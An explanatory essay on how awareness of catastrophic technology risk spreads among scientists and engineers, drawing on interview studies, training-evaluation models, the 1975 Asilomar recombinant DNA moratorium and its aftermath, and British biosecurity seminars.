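# How concern about catastrophic technology risk spreads in research fields and engineering companies

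## What risk awareness is and how to tell whether it changes practice

Risk awareness among scientists and engineers means knowing that one's own work could contribute to a global catastrophe, and treating that risk as part of one's job. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, describe a human-made global catastrophic risk as one that threatens sustained, large-scale loss of life and damage to civilisation across the world. Examples would include a nuclear war, the release of an engineered pathogen, and an artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers could not stop from pursuing goals they never intended.

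The effort to spread this awareness among the people who build the technology is about as old as the atomic bomb. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, traces it to physicists such as Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, who raised the alarm after the Manhattan Project, and to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries have met since the 1950s to discuss nuclear weapons. People with similar worries about biology and AI have since held seminars and conferences, argued with colleagues one at a time, joined advisory boards, invested in companies and taken jobs inside them. Funders have backed some of this work. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records a grant of about $2.7 million to the University of Cambridge for 2015 to 2018. The grant's stated aims included best practices for handling such risks and a much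 larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers "aware of the task".

A project can enlarge that community without changing any of the work done in laboratories or data centres. Practice change means that people act differently, for example by dropping an experiment, delaying a release or adding a check. It is harder to bring about than a larger community, and much harder to prove.

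### Laboratory safety, research ethics and safety culture

Ordinary laboratory safety protects the people in and around the building. The World Health Organization defines biosafety as the practices that prevent accidental exposure to pathogens or their accidental release, and laboratory biosecurity as the control of materials against theft, loss and misuse, according to *Education and Security* (Mancini, 2016), a doctoral thesis on teaching life scientists about deliberately caused disease. A virologist can follow all the rules for both and never ask whether the planned experiment is worth the danger, or whether the published method would let a stranger repeat it. Sundaram thinks many researchers probably picture risk only as a threat to themselves and their labmates. One microbiologist told Nathan and Hyams about trying to warn the people working on horsepox, a relative of the smallpox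 virus, and said they had no idea how controversial the work would be.

Sundaram finds that most professional codes of research ethics deal with conduct inside the discipline, such as plagiarism, discrimination, and consent from research participants. A study can meet all of these requirements and still be dual-use research, meaning work done for a good purpose whose results others could use to cause harm.

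Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats danger when no rule settles the matter, whereas awareness belongs to individual people. A doctoral student may worry a great deal about where a project leads while the head of the laboratory, who controls the equipment and the choice of topic, does not want to discuss it. Conversely, a firm may have sound habits for dealing with spills and outages although nobody there has ever thought about a catastrophe.

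Treating the danger as part of one's job is the hardest part of the definition to meet. A computer scientist whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed said that colleagues in AI know someone will have to create institutions and laws to control what they are building, "but they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job".

### Wanting to build safely and having to

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, divided the ways to get AI developers to choose safe designs into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures impose constraints or incentives, such as a law that forbids a certain design, and should work even on developers who do not want to build safely. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build safely, for example through a social norm within the field or a warning from someone they respect.

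Baum holds that intrinsic factors can decide whether extrinsic measures succeed. People's reaction to a rule may matter more than the penalty for breaking it. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them, because most owners react well to the idea. Some believe a constitutional ban on burning the flag might lead to more flag burning, as a protest against the ban. Neither example concerns AI. Baum explains that little research existed on promoting beneficial AI, so he drew on better-studied areas such as environmental protection. The examples make his claim plausible, though the flag case is a conjecture, and they don't show how large the effect would be among programmers.

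*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of work on AI with general, human-level abilities, reports a stronger version of the claim. It says that regulation may lead researchers to look for ways round it, and that intrinsic measures are more likely to be effective, alone or combined with extrinsic ones. (The abstract of the original paper says only "at least as important".) The survey also lists practical suggestions. Researchers who favour safe AI can form visible groups and hold meetings. Advocates can present AI researchers as good people whose jobs are not threatened by safety. They can also ask researchers to declare in public that they care about safety and remind them when they fall short, in the hope that the resulting discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, will lead them to believe what they declared. Another suggestion is to recruit car makers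 and the military as allies because they want safe AI. This is listed as an intrinsic measure but seems to rely on an incentive, since researchers want to please such organisations to get their funding.

Self-governance, the rules that a research field or industry sets and enforces on itself, can also fall on either side of the distinction. Baum counts institutional policies as extrinsic. A professional rule that members must obey to keep their membership constrains unwilling members, whoever wrote it.

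### Five channels

Sundaram focuses more on where such measures can take hold. She asks what shapes a technology in practice, including how scientists learn their trade, and objects to treating the governance of science as a choice between state control and leaving researchers alone. She proposes working through education, professional bodies, policy engagement, collective action and public outreach.

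Education reaches people before their habits are set, so Sundaram would put catastrophic risk into compulsory modules fitted to each science, much as engineering degrees already teach engineering ethics. The doctorate is the weak point, because supervisors direct research in response to their own funding and career pressures, and a student who raises awkward questions may suffer for it. She therefore wants universities themselves to commit to addressing risk, so that students can bypass a supervisor who refuses to. Professional bodies, which write codes and influence training, reach established scientists. They could also connect laboratory scientists with treaties such as the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. She thinks the convention's expert meetings should include more than the same few scientists each year. She would also have professional bodies disclose what they take from arms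 and fossil-fuel companies.

Policy engagement brings scientists into contact with the officials who write the rules, since experts on a technology may have no power to regulate it. Collective action helps senior scientists who have private fears but hesitate to voice them alone. Sundaram gives the example of an oath on climate change that Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British membership organisation, asks researchers to sign. Groups can also turn down money from organisations such as the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads and, by Sundaram's account, channels over £8.5 million to more than 50 universities. Public outreach works indirectly, because politicians have to respond to pressure from voters.

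Most of this is a proposal. Sundaram cites a famous precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which geneticists agreed limits on their own experiments. She also has some direct evidence from interviews with members of community biology laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies. Many of these laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics, and some screen applicants or require people to work in pairs or groups. Members have a motive besides conscience, because damage to their reputation would hurt them badly and they need outsiders to see that they behave well. This makes it hard to separate intrinsic measures from extrinsic ones.

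### Fifteen interviews in AI and biotechnology

Influencing a research culture requires some idea of what researchers already think. Nathan and Hyams, who work on politics at the University of Warwick, held fifteen in-depth interviews of thirty to eighty minutes with people in AI and in biotechnology involving pathogens, drawn from universities, companies and civil society. They started with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked interviewees to suggest others, and then looked for people to fill gaps in seniority, field, location, gender and familiarity with policy. Four-fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. Two-thirds were men, and more than a third were at the top of their field. They coded the transcripts, revised the codes as they reread, and identified four themes.

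Nathan and Hyams call the most striking of these the engineering mindset, a strong pull towards understanding how something works and building it, which leaves little curiosity for rules and politics. A senior AI researcher said he would rather live in a world where he never had to think about such things, which he found "boring and distressing". An epidemiologist regarded governance as something that needs to happen but that other people have a passion for. On this view, interest in governance is a matter of taste that a scientist can respectably lack. Yet the interviewees discussed policy in detail, from the screening of DNA orders to the rules of journals, and tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Nathan and Hyams see two possible explanations. Scientists may care more than they admit to one another, which would fit Sundaram's remark about private fears,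 or the interviews may have attracted the few who do care. The difference matters to anyone planning a conference, because encouraging people to speak up could change a field quickly only if many of them were already worried.

Interviewees described fields that regulate themselves largely by default. A leading biologist said the trouble was that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Several spoke approvingly of the consortium of companies that sell made-to-order DNA, which is largely voluntary and covers around 80% of orders. A scientist who helped set it up recalled standing up to people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. Interviewees doubted that anything like the 1975 agreement could be reached today, and one thought the safe record of genetic engineering since then had convinced biologists that there had been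 nothing to worry about. Almost nobody mentioned the public having a role in these decisions.

Interviewees' first explanation for how people behave was self-interest, or "pure incentives". They said it explained good conduct, since a company known to have sold the DNA behind a lethal outbreak would face ruin. They said it also explained neglect, because technical work pays best and people with technical skill who try policy work in Washington drift back to California for the salaries. Most thought well of the incentives in universities, where a researcher who ignores the rules loses funding. One disagreed, arguing that academics explore whatever someone warns them about, so a public warning about a destructive and accessible technology can help complete the instructions for building it. People who spread awareness of a specific danger have to take this risk into account.

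The theme of norms and persuasion covers motives other than gain. A biologist who had improved governance by finding arrangements that suited everybody insisted that he was "not trying to convince anybody", but conceded that his own experience had convinced him. Interviewees expected a prominent disaster to change attitudes quickly. They also said that fashion has an influence. Funders prefer exciting work to the dull problem of predicting what a DNA sequence will do, although solving it would help to govern DNA synthesis. An AI researcher said that only a small minority took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. Surveys have asked far more AI researchers about this. A few interviewees said that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, kept researchers engaged with governance.

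The interviews suggested a mismatch that Nathan and Hyams call Collingridge misalignment. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects, and that by the time it has matured, so much may depend on it that reform comes too late. Early-stage researchers therefore have more influence than they may suppose. In the interviews, those who could steer a technology early tended to disregard their influence over it, while those interested in governing it worked in adjacent fields and had little say. For instance, a researcher used to the norms around DNA synthesis was amazed to find none in the neighbouring field of protein design. There were exceptions, including an artificial life researcher who worried directly about misaligned AI.

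The authors blame the engineering mindset and the fact that small chances of enormous harm confuse most people, who either dismiss the subject or leave it to a few obsessives. Existing ethics frameworks do not solve the problem. Responsible Research and Innovation, an approach that asks scientists to reflect on the social effects of their work, does not cover global catastrophic risk. Nathan and Hyams also cite studies in which scientists treated ethics as a box-ticking exercise, and Baum expects this sort of reaction to weaken rules imposed from outside. Because of the misalignment, an awareness campaign may reach many concerned scientists but nobody who decides on the next dangerous experiment.

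Fifteen interviews cannot show how common any of these attitudes is, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim otherwise. Recruiting through contacts and referrals tends to find people with something to say about governance. No interviewee worked in China. The journal received the paper in January 2021, before chatbots introduced the general public to arguments about AI risk, so the remarks on AI reflect earlier attitudes. An interviewee who calls colleagues indifferent is describing how they appear, which may differ from what they think.

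### Four levels of training evaluation, and the question of cost

Many companies have evaluated staff training with Donald Kirkpatrick's model, which separates four levels of effect. Mancini applies the model to biosecurity teaching, and it suits other attempts to spread awareness equally well. For dangerous technology, evaluators also need to check whether a change in practice lasts when it causes a delay or loses a sale, as safety measures often do.

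| Level | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did participants like it and take an interest? | Feedback forms |
| Learning | Did their knowledge, skills or attitudes change? | Tests before and after, essays |
| Behaviour | Do they work differently afterwards? | Project files, new checks, abandoned experiments |
| Results | Did the organisation change, or the danger shrink? | Fewer laboratory infections, thefts or releases |
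| Cost (added to Kirkpatrick's four) | Does the change last when it costs time, money or standing? | Conduct under a deadline or when a rival pulls ahead |

Suppose a university gives forty virologists an afternoon seminar on dual-use research. Thirty-seven of them rate it four or five out of five, and the average mark on a short test about past misuse of biology and the treaty against it rises from 45 to 85 per cent. Twelve months later, someone checks the department's project files and finds that the same experiments have gone ahead on the same schedule, nobody has asked the safety committee for advice they would not have sought before, and nobody has cut a paragraph from a manuscript. The seminar scored very well on reaction and learning but had no visible effect on behaviour or results. This does not mean that anyone was insincere. Most attendees may have been too junior to choose their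 experiments, or the terms of a grant may have already fixed the work.

Success at one level is therefore weak evidence for success at the next. The studies that Mancini reviews disagree on how closely the levels are linked. Some found strong links between reaction and the later levels but weaker ones among learning, behaviour and results, while others found links among those three. Critics also say the model leaves out an organisation's culture and resources, which prevented any change in the invented department.

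Mancini's data cover 180 respondents from a series of European biosecurity seminars. Majorities reported knowing more afterward about each of four topics, including the treaty that bans biological weapons. When asked whether some of the research they studied could present a dual-use issue, 48 said yes and 118 said no. Some of the 118 were no doubt right, but the answers suggest that people can easily learn about a danger in general without connecting it to their own work.

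His evidence on behaviour was mainly the impressions of professors who had helped teach the course. One saw former students handle solvents and protect themselves differently from students who had not taken it. Another reported that colleagues now complained of awkward questions about waste disposal. A less hopeful professor thought students could retell the case from class but might not cope with a new one. The same professor added that students are in too weak a position to insist on a precaution when a senior colleague dismisses it.

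When safety and self-interest agree, as in the arrangements that suited everybody in the biologist's account, good conduct reveals little about what would happen if they diverged. A DNA company's commitment to screening orders becomes visible when a customer it turns away can buy from a rival outside the consortium, because the company then loses more by refusing. A precaution that lasts only three years may still have made those years safer, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it.

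### Self-reports and counterfactuals

Much of the evidence about awareness is self-reported. People who have just attended a seminar on dual-use research know which answer the organiser hopes for. Teachers who built a course want it to have worked, and Mancini taught on some of the programmes he assessed. Companies have a commercial interest in appearing careful. The interviewees who saw themselves as exceptions may have sincerely believed that they cared more than their colleagues, but that belief does not show that they acted on it. Order books, project files, release dates and minutes of meetings are better evidence because people usually keep them for some purpose other than impressing an evaluator.

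Even a well-documented change needs to be compared with what would have happened without the effort. In the invented department, suppose that one laboratory canceled a risky experiment that summer and its head credited the seminar. The funder might already have turned the proposal down in the spring, or the head might have worried about the experiment for years and come to the seminar for that reason. People who attend such events mostly choose to, so comparing them with people who stayed away mixes the effect of the event with the concern attendees already had.

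Courses allow better comparisons. One professor Mancini interviewed planned to compare how first-year and second-year students behaved in the laboratory. A university could go further by giving a seminar to its departments in random order and inspecting every department's project files before the later ones took it. A single conference or the founding of a company happens only once, so researchers have to assess its effect from the order of events, documents from the time, and what similar fields or firms did without it.

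The seminar's effect on danger is the hardest to trace, because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that does not occur. One of the professors expected never to have tangible data, only indirect signs such as accidents that do not happen. An institution can count its infections and thefts over the years, but global catastrophes are so rare that most people would have expected a decade without one even if the seminar had never been held.

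## How geneticists paused their own experiments at Asilomar

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments in recombinant DNA research, a field that several of the eleven had helped create. Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different sources and joining the pieces. A bacterium that takes up the joined molecule copies it as it multiplies, so a laboratory can make many copies of a chosen gene.

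### From a student's project to a public letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had turned up in some early polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that such bacteria could spread harmful genes among people, and he telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed the part of the work that involved *E. coli*, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Evidence that concern changed what researchers did is rarely this direct, although a co-worker's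 move to Michigan the following spring also helped to make the postponement indefinite.

Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz had taken an undergraduate class on the medical, eugenic and military uses of moving genes. She chose the SV40 project anyway, partly because it might help cancer research and partly because she thought changing people's genes was still a long way off. The class had made her think about genetic engineering in general, but it took a virologist's objection to a specific experiment, made to the head of the laboratory, to stop the work.

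Berg asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended it in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, but the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA. That subject came up in June at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described work he was doing with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had joined two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, using an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to other DNA cut in the same way. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic.

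Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers. The next morning, the remaining attendees took about half an hour to vote to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to set up a committee, and to publish the letter. The journal *Science* printed it in September. When the academy asked Singer who should lead the committee, she suggested Berg, a friend with whom she had already discussed the SV40 experiment.

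Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in July. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would create plasmids that gave bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or to other viral DNA. The committee asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not defer, any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might have to wait or never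 happen.

### Did scientists obey the moratorium?

The pause lasted about seven months, and accounts agree that scientists kept to it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a US bioethics commission considering human cloning, reports no known violation. Sundaram writes more cautiously that scientists complied as far as anyone can know.

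Her caution is reasonable. None of these accounts describes anyone inspecting laboratories, so the claim depends on no breach having come to light. There is also some positive evidence. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments of the first type that he had already begun. However, around 1972 the NIH had started sharing certain hybrid viruses only with researchers in the same community who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep it. Those lapses became known, which makes it a little less likely that widespread cheating in 1974 would have stayed secret.

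The halt was also limited to two types of experiment, so other work with recombinant DNA could go on. It did not stop people from preparing to make money, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. The application did not break any promise, but Yi describes how reservations among Stanford's own biochemists forced the university and Cohen to justify it.

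### Four days in February 1975

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The journalists had to hold their stories until the meeting ended.

Working groups had prepared proposals on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The plasmid group presented a long, strict scheme for classifying experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. The virus group recommended, in two pages, existing precautions for most work. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented because he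 wanted safer carriers for the DNA first, and a day later the group also recommended them. When James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and a signatory of the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without the plasmid group's restrictions, Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, helped the meeting past this deadlock by promoting biological containment. This means using bacteria, viruses or plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, whereas physical containment uses equipment and procedures to keep organisms inside. His proposal turned part of the argument into an engineering problem, which suited the audience. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer carrier by morning.

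On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and said that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the participants argued over it until lunch the next day. When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, four or five people opposed it. They included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

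The agreement allowed most experiments to resume, with stricter containment for those estimated to be riskier. Scientists would continue to defer some experiments, including those with DNA from dangerous pathogens. The organisers published the final version that June as *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

### How a show of hands became a condition of funding

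The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement almost immediately as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 (Singer 1977, *Testimony/California State Legislature*). Singer told the legislators that nobody had yet shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism.

Several circumstances made the pause possible. The field was small and its members attended the same courses and conferences, so a student's objection could quickly reach an instructor and then the head of a laboratory. The people asking for restraint were doing the work themselves. Berg had already put off his own experiment, and Boyer and Cohen signed a letter that restricted the use of their own technique. Colleagues had to wait for a meeting less than a year away, which is easier to accept than giving up a line of research. Most of them could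 go back to work afterwards, though under awkward conditions.

In Baum's terms, the moratorium was an intrinsic measure and the guidelines were an extrinsic one. The voluntary stage helped produce the binding one, because the funder adopted rules that leading researchers had already accepted. The guidelines formally covered federally supported work, but Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded scientists generally followed them too. In his account, they did so at first because they worried about the hazard, and soon also because they understood that a breach could damage public trust and put the research at risk.

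### Breaches of the guidelines

Within a year, researchers competing to clone genes broke the new rules. At UCSF, Axel Ullrich was trying to clone the rat gene for insulin, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, for such work, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, another researcher in San Francisco, used it without waiting for certification. After discussions with the NIH, Ullrich destroyed his insulin clones on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The laboratory's directors announced the success in May without mentioning the violation, which became public only when *Science* reported it on 30 September.

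Cook-Deegan accepts that the breach began because the researchers confused approval with certification, but it is less clear when they learned of their mistake. He writes in one place that they learned of it on 1 March, and in another that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February, almost four weeks before he confirmed that the cloning had worked. Investigations by the university and the NIH led to no further action, but in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case questioned some of their findings. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the San Francisco group had finished so fast, while a Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking considerably longer. Obeying the rules could evidently slow a laboratory down in a race. Yi sees the breach as a sign that the rules did not effectively control the commercial contest to clone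 genes.

The plasmid turned out to be safe, and the NIH certified it in July. According to Cook-Deegan, it was safer than the one Ullrich used for the authorised repeat. The episode is therefore evidence that the researchers did not comply with the rules, but it does not show that they put anyone in danger.

By contrast, rules tied to funding worked in the case of Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School, who openly considered the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, officials suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators found muddled paperwork and an attempt to pressure Harvard's safety committee, but no violation of the laboratory rules. His own staff said that he had followed them.

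Investigators found only one breach to be deliberate. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He violated both the DNA guidelines and the rules protecting people in research, and Cook-Deegan considers the second violation much more serious. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to his NIH grant applications.

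### How the rules loosened

The Asilomar participants could not settle how great the risk was by discussion alone, because the experiments that would show it were often the ones they considered too risky. Anderson and a British colleague had already presented data suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. In 1977, scientists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of turning this strain into a dangerous pathogen.

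The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. It then loosened them over several years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Parts of the original agreement were still in force in 1990. Cook-Deegan doubts that heavier or less flexible rules would have held up as well, since the hazards looked more speculative each year while the rewards grew. He thinks loosening the rules helped keep scientists inside the system.

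According to one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, some biologists concluded more broadly that there had been nothing to worry about. Fredrickson objects to judging the conference by what happened later, whether that is the absence of disasters or the medical benefits. His approach is fair to people who had to decide in 1975, but it doesn't help in estimating how much danger the pause removed. Judging by the later evidence, it probably didn't remove much. There is strong evidence that Asilomar changed researchers' behaviour, but little that it prevented a catastrophe. The reassuring results also came from tests of particular bacteria and plasmids, so they are of little use in judging the next technology.

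### Who was missing, and what they did not discuss

By Sundaram's count, about 150 molecular biologists, a few lawyers and one bioethicist made up nearly everyone at Asilomar apart from the journalists. The organisers said they had limited attendance to allow a frank and searching discussion of the risks. During the conference, a letter arrived from the activist group Science for the People, signed by bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists. The signatories wrote that the field could not regulate this work wisely alone and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

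Outsiders soon joined the debate, but by then the scientists had defined the problem, and most of the public argument was about whether their precautions were good enough. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a ban that would have covered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NIH committee later held open meetings and included experts in law, ethics and consumer advocacy.

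Charles Weiner, a historian of science, objected mainly to this narrowing. The conference focused on the safety of the new tools, "on the means, not the ends", as GMWatch (2025) quotes him. He thought the organisers had turned the whole issue into a technical problem with a technical solution. They left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The programme had a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the lawyers spent much of it on liability and regulation. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who took part, complained that same year that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical effects, as Inf'OGM (2025) reports.

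Defenders of the narrow agenda argue that a wider one would have produced no agreement. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an excerpt from an opinion article, reports a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. This is plausible, since the participants could barely agree on containment in four days. But it also supports much of Weiner's case, because it means the method works for questions that specialists can settle and helps little with others. In 1975, biological weapons seemed to belong elsewhere because states had recently signed a treaty against them. Omitting them looks worse now that states and others are known to have defied the treaty.

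Sundaram also asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall harsher regulation. Some clearly were. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinner, warned the conference that its recommendations might harden into legislation, and the lawyers' evening session made the threat vivid. Yet Berg had postponed his experiment in 1971, when hardly anyone outside the field knew about it, and the scientists who signed the 1974 letter themselves asked a government agency for guidelines. The motives were probably mixed from the start, with fear of the law growing as the argument became public. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research from 1977 onwards, and none became law. The guidelines may have helped to defeat them, as may the growing evidence that the research was safe. *Taking responsibility*, an anniversary article on the conference, argues that such self-regulation gives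 scientists autonomy in the short run but has eventually bred distrust.

### The fiftieth anniversary

People in other fields have often asked for their own "Asilomar moment", and AI researchers held a conference at the same place in 2017. Biologists recently halted work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos, the bioengineer Drew Endy and the Science History Institute brought about 300 people from six continents to Asilomar (Los Angeles Review of Books, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). The guests included policymakers, artists and members of civil society groups as well as scientists and people from industry (Global Young Academy, *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the “Spirit of Asilomar”*). This partly answered the old complaint about attendance, but David Kong, a participant, still called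 the gathering "our own collective bubble" (Kong 2025, *On Trust*).

Participants spent three months drafting and endorsing separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than issuing a common statement. They gave no joint verdict on whether to repeat the 1975 model. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 passed, each with the support of at least 10% of attendees, or roughly thirty people. One condemns biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting did not address. Another deals with organisms that cannot be kept inside a laboratory because companies release them on purpose, such as the engineered microbes now on American farmland.

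The participants also discussed Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left the sequences of known human viruses out of its training data as a precaution. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put such data back and posted the altered version online.

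## Seminars for biologists and safety rules for student teams

The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 left biological weapons off their agenda. About thirty years later, Malcolm Dando, who worked in peace studies at the University of Bradford, and Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, began visiting biology departments to find out whether researchers thought about such weapons. Governments had taken more interest in the subject since the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The members of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention had also chosen codes of conduct for scientists as the topic of their 2005 meetings, but a code can do little if scientists have never considered the danger.

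According to the University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research*, Dando and Rappert wanted the seminars to tell practising researchers about the debates over dual-use research and get them to discuss the policies others had proposed in response.

### An hour on the mousepox experiment

Most of the seminars took the place of a department's regular research talk. Rappert, Chevrier and Dando explain in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* that departments expected staff to attend these talks, so the audience would include people who thought weapons had nothing to do with their work. The organisers approached 85 departments at 75 British universities. Between October 2004 and May 2005 they ran 25 seminars, all but one in the United Kingdom, with an average audience of 25.

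Dando and Rappert (2005) describe their seminars in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*. They showed a slide about an experiment or a proposed policy, asked the room a question, and tried to let the discussion run until everyone who wished to speak had done so. They could cover eight to ten slides in an hour. They recorded the sessions, promised anonymity, and each analysed the transcripts independently. They had decided against a questionnaire because earlier interviews showed little awareness of dual-use issues, which meant many biologists might have misunderstood or dismissed the questions. They also wanted scientists to challenge one another, which a lecture would not have encouraged.

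In the main example, Australian researchers reported in 2001 that adding a gene to mousepox, a virus that infects mice, had unexpectedly enabled the virus to overcome some animals' natural resistance. Security specialists worried about what a similar change might do to a virus that infects people. The organisers asked whether the *Journal of Virology* should have published the result, and whether the researchers should also have talked to *New Scientist*, a popular magazine. They then asked whether anyone should have done the experiment if the danger had been clear beforehand, and whether a national committee to oversee such work would help.

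Few participants knew of the experiment, which surprised the organisers so much that they began asking each audience about it directly. They rarely found more than one person in ten who had heard of it. Nobody explained how advances in biology might help someone to make a weapon, even to reject the idea. Participants almost never mentioned the treaty, and those who did rarely understood it. Across 24 British seminars, Rappert and colleagues counted only 19 people who brought up any relevant information that the organisers had not supplied, and three of them got it wrong.

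The organisers concluded that most participants had thought little about dual-use questions before the seminars. They may have underestimated awareness, because they judged it from discussions in which some people never spoke, and because a biologist could have worried about misuse without knowing about mousepox. But the departments that agreed to host a seminar were probably more interested than those that did not, so awareness across British biology may have been even lower than the organisers thought.

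Once the discussion started, most speakers thought that scientists should do such experiments and that journals should publish them. Some argued that the knowledge would help in developing defences, or that restrictions would hinder only honest people. Others pointed out that researchers who do not publish lose their funding. The most common argument was that science is inevitable, because somebody will do the experiment anyway. One participant compared restraint to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Some speakers also claimed that everyone in the field would soon know of any result, while others said that published papers leave out so much that few readers could repeat the work. These claims are hard to reconcile, so when only one came up, the organisers raised the other.

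The seminar leaders had more trouble with the claim that science cannot be steered. At first they showed a slide comparing the small sums spent on many tropical diseases with the money recently made available for research on likely biological weapons. They hoped it would show that people choose which science gets done, but it usually ended the conversation. They did better when they waited for a participant to mention funding and then asked how that fitted with the claim.

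Responses from two audiences make it doubtful that biologists would favour restraint if they knew more. One British seminar consisted largely of first-year biology students, who presumably knew less than their teachers, yet most of those who spoke wanted to limit publication, give up some lines of research and impose oversight. In the United States, where nearly all the host organisations received money for biodefence research, several people at a typical seminar already knew about the policy debates, yet they responded in broadly the same way as people elsewhere. A single student audience is weak evidence, but a well-informed biologist can also have good reasons to oppose a particular safeguard. For example, several participants said that people reviewing an experiment beforehand cannot foresee its results, and the mousepox researchers had not foreseen theirs.

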